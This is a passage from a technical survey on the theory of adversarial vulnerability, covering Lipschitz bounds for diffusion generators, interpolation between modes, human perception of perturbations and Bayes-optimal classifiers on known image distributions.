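A deterministic diffusion sampler also has as many latent variables as output numbers. As explained in the second section, having many latent variables allows 2L to be small compared with D, the typical distance between two images, only if the variables all contribute about equally. In that case, 2L could be as low as 2.6% of D for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 output numbers.

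Generated photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures generated by diffusion models, one class at a time, and found that the variance in the i-th most variable direction falls roughly as i to a power between −1 and −1.4. L must be at least the standard deviation in the most variable direction. If this pattern held across all 12,288 dimensions, 2L would be at least 45% of D for a power of −1 and at least 81% for −1.4, by this report's own calculation. The extra latent variables would then do little to strengthen the bound.

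Equal dimensions can also remove the distinction between in-distribution and unconstrained robustness. If the sampler is invertible and its outputs cover the whole image space, every perturbed image is itself a possible output, however improbable. The defence from the fourth section, which projects images onto the generator's range, then has no effect.

Many samplers add fresh noise after each step, and Tam and Dunson include this noise in the latent vector. For a 64 by 64 colour image and 256 steps, that vector has about 3.2 million numbers. Their constant is the product of one factor per step, but each step must act on the whole vector, including the noise for later steps.

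An estimate of L based only on how each step changes the current image could be far too small, because it ignores the noise added along the way. Suppose each step halves a number and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.87, which keeps the variance at 1. After 20 steps the starting value has almost no influence, but the output is still a standard Gaussian, and the map from all the noise to the output has L = 1. So L need not be small even if every step shrinks distances. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports constants below 1 for every step except the last in a diffusion model that estimates signals.

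In the ideal limit of very small steps, the deterministic and random samplers produce the same distribution. Any classifier is then equally robust on samples from either, so a vulnerability bound can use whichever map has the smaller constant.

### Samples between modes

Trained diffusion models put some of their output between modes. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained one on numbers from three Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.05. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell in the gaps between the Gaussians, where there was no training data. These became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 Gaussians, the model filled gaps only between nearest neighbours.

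This happened because the network learned a smoothed version of the score, which it uses to remove noise. The score is the direction and rate at which the log-density of the noisy data rises fastest. The true score changes abruptly between two narrow modes, but the network learned a gradual change. A similar effect may explain errors in pictures. A model trained on images with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon sometimes drew the same shape twice, and a model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands sometimes added or omitted fingers.

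Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, analyses the simplest case, with two training points at −1 and 1. The exact score sends almost every noisy value to one of the two points. Chen proves that a score that changes gradually in the middle is close to the smoothest one that fits the data to a given accuracy. Regularised networks are found to learn nearly this shape. With this smoother score, the last stage of generation multiplies values near the middle by 1/(1 − δ) and sends all others to −1 or 1. With less smoothing, δ is closer to 1 and the middle region is narrower.

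This smoothed generator has a finite L, so the 2018 theorem applies. Suppose the last stage begins when the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and δ is also 0.5 there. An original calculation then gives L = 7.4 for the whole map from a standard Gaussian, with 16% of the output strictly between the training points. If a classifier splits the line at zero, 6.1% of the output lies within 0.5 of the label change, and the theorem guarantees at least 5.4%. The bound is again nearly exact, but it guarantees little because the generator is still steep.

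In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) tried to restore the abrupt changes during generation by subtracting a multiple of the score's second derivative. On the three Gaussians, this reduced the number of samples between modes from 250 to 28. On the images of shapes, it reduced the share with repeated shapes from 6.0% to 2.1% but raised the share of blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%.

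A generator must be steeper to place fewer samples between modes. By the boundary inequality in the previous section, the smallest possible L is inversely proportional to the density in the gap, so the drop from 250 to 28 stray samples raises this minimum about ninefold. The original model was already steep. If its 250 stray samples, out of 100,000, were split evenly between two gaps, each half a unit wide, L was at least about 145, although neighbouring modes were only 1 unit apart.

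One can also discard the stray samples. Aithal and colleagues detected them by measuring how much the model's estimate of the final output varied late in generation. In synthetic tests, this method removed over 95% of the stray samples and kept 96% of the valid ones. Such a filter removes the data closest to a change of label, and the remaining latent vectors are no longer Gaussian. The guaranteed share of vulnerable data can therefore fall by as much as the share removed.

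Robot controllers face the same trade-off when several different movements are correct. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that turn Gaussian noise into a sequence of actions. It proves that the number of modes that each receive more than a share τ of the output is at most 1 plus a multiple of L/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between modes.

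The isoperimetric inequality gives a stronger limit. L must exceed Δ/(2|Φ⁻¹(τ)|) for even two modes to each receive more than a fraction τ of the output. For τ = 1%, this threshold is 0.21Δ. At that value of L, the formula of Datres and colleagues allows 118 modes, although at most 99 could each hold more than 1% of the output.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained flow-matching controllers on four navigation tasks and measured stretching along paths between modes. They also measured the bridge fraction, the share of these paths that produced invalid movements.

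| Task | Correct modes | Measured stretching divided by Δ | Bridge fraction | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | Negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | Negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 55% | 41% |

The steeper controllers made fewer invalid movements. They also had far fewer modes to cover, so we can't tell from the four tasks how much of the difference came from steepness.

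### Concentration in diffusion outputs

A 2025 result comes closer to a vulnerability bound for image models. Ghane and colleagues consider any measurement f of a generated image that changes by at most the distance the image moves. Suppose no sampling step stretches distances, except with a probability that falls exponentially with the dimension. Their Theorem 2 then states that f differs from its average by more than s with probability at most

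2 exp(−s²/2) + a term that is negligible in high dimensions.

Such a result would imply a vulnerability bound for every classifier. For two equal classes, f can be the distance from an image to the nearest generated image in the first class. This distance is zero for the half of the data in that class, so its average cannot be large, and few images in the second class can lie far from the first. The same argument with the classes exchanged covers the other half of the data. If s²/(2K²) replaces s²/2 in the formula to allow for a different scale K, at least 95% of the images lie within 4.6K of a label change, by an original calculation. The isoperimetric inequality gives a distance of 2K for a generator with L = K.

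The printed formula has K = 1, which omits the scale of the starting noise. The sampler starts from Gaussian noise with standard deviation 80, so even if no step stretches distances, the map from a standard Gaussian can have a Lipschitz constant of K = 80. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the bound for K = 80 is 370, but two images of this size can be at most 222 apart. The sharper isoperimetric bound is 160, which still exceeds the largest possible image norm of 111.

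K = 1 is too small for photographs because it would limit the standard deviation of average brightness within a class to about 2.3 levels out of 255.

The assumption about the steps is also unproven. Ghane and colleagues support it mainly by showing that the norm of the noisy image falls during sampling. A falling norm does not show that neighbouring points stay close. For example, a map could send positive starting values to 1 and negative ones to −1. With a starting scale of 80, it would reduce the magnitude of 99% of the values, but it would increase the distance between 0.01 and −0.01 from 0.02 to 2.

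They also note that self-attention, which many diffusion networks use to relate distant parts of an image, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. They expect it to be well behaved on inputs that occur in practice but could not verify this.

### Measurements of current image generators

*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) gives the most direct evidence of how much the complete deterministic map from noise to image stretches its input. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, converting an image to noise and back reproduced it less accurately when the map stretched its noise more. The paper also proves, under assumptions about the data, that the probability of some stretching by a factor above 1 approaches 100% as the dimension grows.

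That probability is for real images, which can fall where the model rarely generates anything, but the vulnerability bounds require a limit on stretching near most latent vectors drawn from the Gaussian. A factor above 1 is also only a lower limit on L and does not show how weak the bounds are.

*Conditioning Matters* (2026) measures a diffusion model's velocity at single moments, so its result is not the constant of the complete map. The velocity's Jacobian has tens of thousands of rows and columns, which the paper considers too many for exact calculation. The paper instead uses power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the most stretched direction. It reports the 95th percentile of the estimates along the sampling path, which excludes the steepest places.

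*Geometric Decoupling* (2026) measures how Stable Diffusion 3.5 responds to small changes in a limited set of latent directions, which may not include the steepest one.

*RB-LDC* (2026) efficiently estimates the sensitivity of a latent-diffusion decoder, averaged over latent vectors. This average helps decide which directions to protect from noise, but it does not bound the worst case. It also leaves out the diffusion process before the decoder, which may stretch distances much more than the decoder does.

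Training for better images may make these models steeper. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) reports that diffusion and flow models that reproduced their data better also had larger leading eigenvalues in the Jacobian of the denoising network. It also reports that training with a term that changes these eigenvalues improved the generated samples.

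## Are the label changes that the bounds count really mistakes?

Not all of these label changes are mistakes. The 2018 theorem holds for every way of labelling generated images, including the correct one, so some of the label changes it guarantees may reflect a real change in what the image shows. But trained networks change their labels under perturbations too small for a person to notice, and those changes are mistakes. For some known distributions, the most accurate classifier is robust, yet convolutional networks trained on the same images are easy to fool.

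### The true labels change too

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to any classifier, including a rule that gives every image its true label. If two true classes each cover half of the generated images, at least 95% of those images lie within 2L of a generated image with a different true label, which is a short distance when L is small.

A classifier that labels every generated image correctly has exactly these label changes, and none of them is a mistake. It can still be wrong about images that the generator never produces. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a classifier that is optimal on the data can have adversarial examples if the data leave part of the input space empty, but not if they fill it.

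A classifier can also be wrong because it is too stable. Suppose it labels an image x correctly, and a nearby image x′ has a different true label. The classifier must change its label between x and x′ to get both right. So in the two-class case, a classifier that never changed its label within 2L of the images it gets right would have an error near almost all of them. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues counts only errors, which avoids the question of whether a label change is a mistake, but it places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors.

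### Faces midway between two people

A referee for the 2018 paper by Fawzi and colleagues objected that its bound may depend on images that nobody needs to classify. The referee's example was a face generated from a latent vector midway between those of two existing people. A small perturbation can move this blend across a boundary that the referee called "imaginary", because such faces do not occur in the real data. According to the referee, one could avoid this problem by studying the real distribution of existing people, which is not smooth, or by asking the classifier to label only the relevant part of the generated data.

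According to the referee's final remarks, the reply was that existing generators produce images "from the training distribution". The referee was not convinced but still called the paper "a worthy publication".

One step in the referee's objection is mistaken, the claim that the Gaussian distribution makes the blend even more probable than the two original faces. The Gaussian density is higher at the midpoint, but with 100 latent variables, the midpoint of two independent latent vectors has a length of about 7, while a typical draw has a length of about 10. Only about 7 draws in a million are as short as the midpoint. The better reason to expect many images near a boundary is the isoperimetric inequality, which holds whatever the boundary's shape.

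Setting the blends aside helps only if they make up a large share of the data. Suppose people label 1% of the generated faces "neither" and divide the rest equally between two classes. By an original calculation, at least 94% of all the images still lie within 2L of an image from the other class. Separating the two classes by at least L would require discarding at least 34% of the images. Even a gap of 0.1L would require discarding 4%.

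The referee also compared the result to the unavoidable error when two classes overlap, so that the same image could belong to either. The theorem doesn't require classes to overlap. In the circle example, every point has one definite label, and the guaranteed label changes still exist.

The objection shows that the theorem alone cannot prove that a classifier makes mistakes. It also shows that the theorem may not explain why networks fail on real data, because the classes in real data may be separate. The objection does not affect the theorem's limit on prediction changes for generated images. The reply would extend that limit to photographs only if images near a class boundary were about as common among photographs as among generated images, and Fawzi and colleagues did not measure whether they are.

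### The argument from human vision

Fawzi and colleagues also use the theorem to draw a conclusion about natural images. Written out for a Lipschitz generator, the argument is:

1. If a generator with Lipschitz constant L produces natural images, then for any labelling in which no label covers more than half of them, at least 95% of the images lie within 2L of an image with a different label.
2. People's judgements are such a labelling.
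3. Most images are more than 2L from any image that people would label differently.
4. Therefore no generator with that L produces natural images.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is the theorem. The number of latent variables does not appear in the theorem, but Fawzi and colleagues state the conclusion for generators that are both smooth and high-dimensional, because they expect the limit on robustness to become small relative to the image only when there are many latent variables. Their own generators have 100 latent variables, and the limits are still large at that number, so they see no contradiction with human vision there.

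The second premise needs a convention for what counts as the human answer, since people disagree and their answers depend on how long they look. One can use the majority answer under fixed viewing conditions. But if that answer also defines the true label, a perturbation that changes the answer also changes the true label, so the new answer is not a mistake.

The third premise can be tested by experiment. Perturbations designed against neural networks also influence people, but weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), nearly 400 people in each of three experiments saw two almost identical versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 2 to 16 levels out of 255. With no time limit, people picked the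 version that the networks favoured a few percentage points more often than chance. They still mainly saw the original object, so this bias falls well short of a change of label.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo report much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used networks to search for perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 30 to apply to animal photographs. People saw each perturbed photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. At a norm of 30, those from an adversarially trained network changed the reported category about 90% of the time. When the network aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

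A change with a norm of 30 is spread over 150,528 colour values in these photographs. If the values run from 0 to 1, each typically changes by 8% of the range, and the norm of the change is about 15% of that of a mid-grey image. The third premise fails for these photographs if 2L is 30 or more. The 2018 limits for a quarter of the images were 36% of the typical image norm for house numbers and 10% for CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but human judgements are not clearly robust to changes larger than these limits.

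Some of these label changes are hard to call mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, the standard limit in robustness benchmarks. One changed an image of a house so that both the network and most people identified it as a road, and another turned a sea into a mountain. Benchmarks count both as successful attacks, on the assumption that perturbations within the limit never change the true class.

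*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a strict test for adversarial examples in people. A small perturbation would have to make an arbitrary image, such as one of bananas, look like any chosen class, such as a crocodile. Gaziv and colleagues' targeted perturbations come fairly close to meeting this test for their nine categories, if a perturbation of size 30 counts as small.

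How much a change of norm 30 affects what people see depends on where the changes are. Brightening one of these photographs evenly by 8% of the range gives a norm of about 30 and leaves the animal easy to recognise. Turning a square of 17 by 17 pixels from black to white has about the same norm and could hide an eye. Within the same limit on the norm, the changes produced using the adversarially trained networks added features of another animal. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the norm and not what people can perceive, and they leave bounds on perceptual measures as an open problem.

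The argument does not need to assume that people resist every small perturbation. The theorem limits in-distribution robustness, so it limits how far apart natural images of different classes can be, and a perturbed photograph need not be a natural image. For two equal classes, the limit L ≥ 1.5r from the seventh section therefore requires only that half of all natural images be more than r from the nearest natural image of the other class. Gaziv and colleagues note that a distance of 30 is well below the typical distance between two natural images. This suggests that the condition holds but does not prove it, because the nearest image of another class may be much closer than a typical one and may be missing from any finite collection.

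*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a related theorem that requires no generator. For any classifier of all possible n by n images, perturbations with a Euclidean norm of order √n can change the label of all but a tiny fraction of the images in every class but one. The norm of a typical image grows in proportion to n, so these perturbations become relatively small at high resolution. Dai and Gifford relate this result to human vision, but their theorem gives equal weight to every possible image. Almost all possible images look like noise, so every photograph ever taken could be among the exceptions.

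### Data that allow a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) also start from the robustness of human vision in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, and infer from it that natural images occupy a very small part of the space of possible images. Their first theorem assumes that the data lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and that some classifier stays correct within a distance ε for all but a share δ of the data. At least one class must then have all but δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

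The set consists of the points more than ε from the edge of the region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about volumes, limits how much of a region remains after removing a layer of thickness ε. With ε = 0.1 and 100 dimensions, less than 0.005% of the volume remains.

This condition is less demanding than it sounds. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has only about 0.003% of the volume of a ball of radius 1, although its radius is just 10% smaller. Small volume also doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add the separation described in the fifth section. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ, where γ is the largest share of any class that lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

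They call such data "concentrated", which can be confusing. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) of how data affect robustness, high concentration means that a set's probability grows quickly when the set is enlarged. The impossibility theorems rely on this property, which makes robustness harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling data in small volumes "localized".

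The 2018 theorem is compatible with the assumption that the data occupy little volume, but it conflicts with the assumption that the classes are separated. The images produced by a Lipschitz generator with 100 latent variables and 3,072 outputs occupy zero volume in the output space, and the theorem still guarantees label changes near most of them. A single smooth generator cannot keep its classes separated, because it must assign some probability to the space between them.

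An original calculation shows how strong the conflict is. Suppose a classifier stays correct within ε of one image from each of two classes. The images must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels. If a single generator with Lipschitz constant L produces two equal true classes, the isoperimetric inequality then implies that

robust error ≥ Φ(2ε/L) − 1/2.

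The minimum is 8% at ε = 0.1L, 34% at 0.5L and 48% at L. A classifier that gives every image the same label has an error of 50%, so at ε = L no classifier can do much better. For data from such a generator, δ + γ cannot be lower than these figures.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) calculates the lowest possible error under attack directly from the class distributions. For a finite set of images with two labels, the method pairs images of opposite classes that an attacker could turn into the same image. Under attack, every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair. The method doesn't require a smooth generator or a classifier that makes errors on unaltered images, so it can measure how much vulnerability the data make unavoidable.

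Pal and colleagues illustrate their result with data on a sphere. One class lies in a small cap, with its density rising without limit towards the centre, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. An earlier bound by Shafahi and colleagues depends on the highest density of a class, so it doesn't rule out a robust classifier here, and a flat cut along the edge of the cap is one. In 100 dimensions, almost all of the second class lies about 90 degrees from the centre of the cap. This leaves a nearly empty gap between the classes, so a single generator would need a very large L to produce both.

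### Volume and resolution in photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes occupy small volumes. For each class, they fitted a box around the images and aligned it with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, their figures imply that the geometric mean of the box's sides was 45% of the pixel range at 32 by 32 pixels and 5% at 96 by 96. Food photographs and AI-generated pictures showed the same trend.

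These boxes may be too small. Each seed class had only 300 photographs, so the researchers made 100 altered copies of each photograph to have enough points. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. They also did not measure separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

With volumes this small, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative for realistic attacks. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, it would be informative only for perturbations that typically change each colour value by half its range. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolutions. For one classifier that used CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The Euclidean norm of the perturbation roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, but the norm of an image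 grows about sixfold over the same range.

The typical change was a third of a brightness level out of 255 at the lower resolution and a tenth of a level at the higher one. No person would see a different seed after such a change, so these label changes are mistakes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes come from high-dimensional geometry and the data, or from the design of the networks.

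### The best possible classifier for known data

To separate these causes, we need to know how robust the most accurate classifier is. This Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label for each image, so computing it requires the exact distribution of each class.

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) studies generators that multiply a latent vector by a matrix and then apply an increasing function to each output. It proves that the share of images that the optimal classifier labels correctly but whose label an attacker can change approaches zero as the number of pixels grows. This holds if the matrix's smallest stretching factor grows fast enough relative to the perturbation.

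This does not contradict the 2018 theorem, whose guarantee also vanishes if L grows while the perturbation stays the same size. In the main example, the norm of an image grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If the perturbation is instead a fixed share r of that norm, the ratio ε/L is about r√d, where d is the number of latent variables. Adding pixels then doesn't change the ratio, but having fewer latent variables lowers it and weakens the guarantee.

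They also fitted mixtures of Gaussians to handwritten 0s and 6s and attacked the optimal classifier for images from the fitted model. With 1, 10 and 100 latent variables in each Gaussian, the classifier failed on a 6 at perturbations of 22.6, 11 and 7. Each figure comes from a single image. They designed the attack against a separately trained network, so attacking the optimal classifier directly might have required much smaller perturbations.

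The most direct comparison with trained networks comes from Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class and drew new images from the mixtures, producing 12 datasets of faces and 3 of digits with known distributions. The faces are somewhat blurred but realistic. The tasks include telling smiling from unsmiling faces and 0s from 6s. The optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate.

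The robustness of the optimal classifier depends on whether the classes vary by the same amount in the directions where each varies least. If they do, and the noise around each class is small, almost every image is robust to perturbations of up to half the distance between the classes. If one class varies very little in a direction in which the other varies a lot, moving an image from the first class slightly in that direction makes the second class more probable.

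Suppose, for example, that both classes are one-dimensional Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The optimal classifier assigns a point to the narrow class only if it lies within 0.03 of zero. It is right about 98.7% of the time, but a step of 0.03 can move any point out of the narrow class's region. The new label is the best guess for a point drawn from the data at the new location, but it is wrong for a point that an attacker has moved there from the narrow class.

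Richardson and Weiss created both situations with the same face data. When they gave all the Gaussians equally small noise, fooling the optimal classifier of male and female faces took a mean Euclidean change of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. After they added one widely spread Gaussian to each class, the mean change needed fell to 0.9. Changes below about 1.5 were almost impossible to see.

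They then trained convolutional networks on the 15 datasets with equal noise, for which the optimal classifier is robust. Every network was accurate, and every one was vulnerable to much smaller changes than the optimal classifier. For smiling faces, the mean changes needed were:

| Classifier | Mean change needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
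| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine fits a boundary that leaves a wide margin around the training examples, and a radial kernel lets that boundary curve. Since this machine was trained on the same images as the network, neither the data nor the number of examples can explain the network's weakness. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, nor did training them on up to a million images. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network only at a setting that substantially reduced its accuracy.

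The robustness figures for trained classifiers depend on the strength of the attack. A radial kernel's scores can be nearly flat away from the training examples, which makes it harder for an attack that follows slopes to find the smallest change that alters the label. The support vector machine's figure may therefore be too high. The network's figure is already low, and any error in it would also be an overestimate.

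Richardson and Weiss found the same ranking on real celebrity photographs and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where nobody knows the optimal classifier. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the radial support vector machine was on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional network, so it may have traded accuracy for part of its robustness there.
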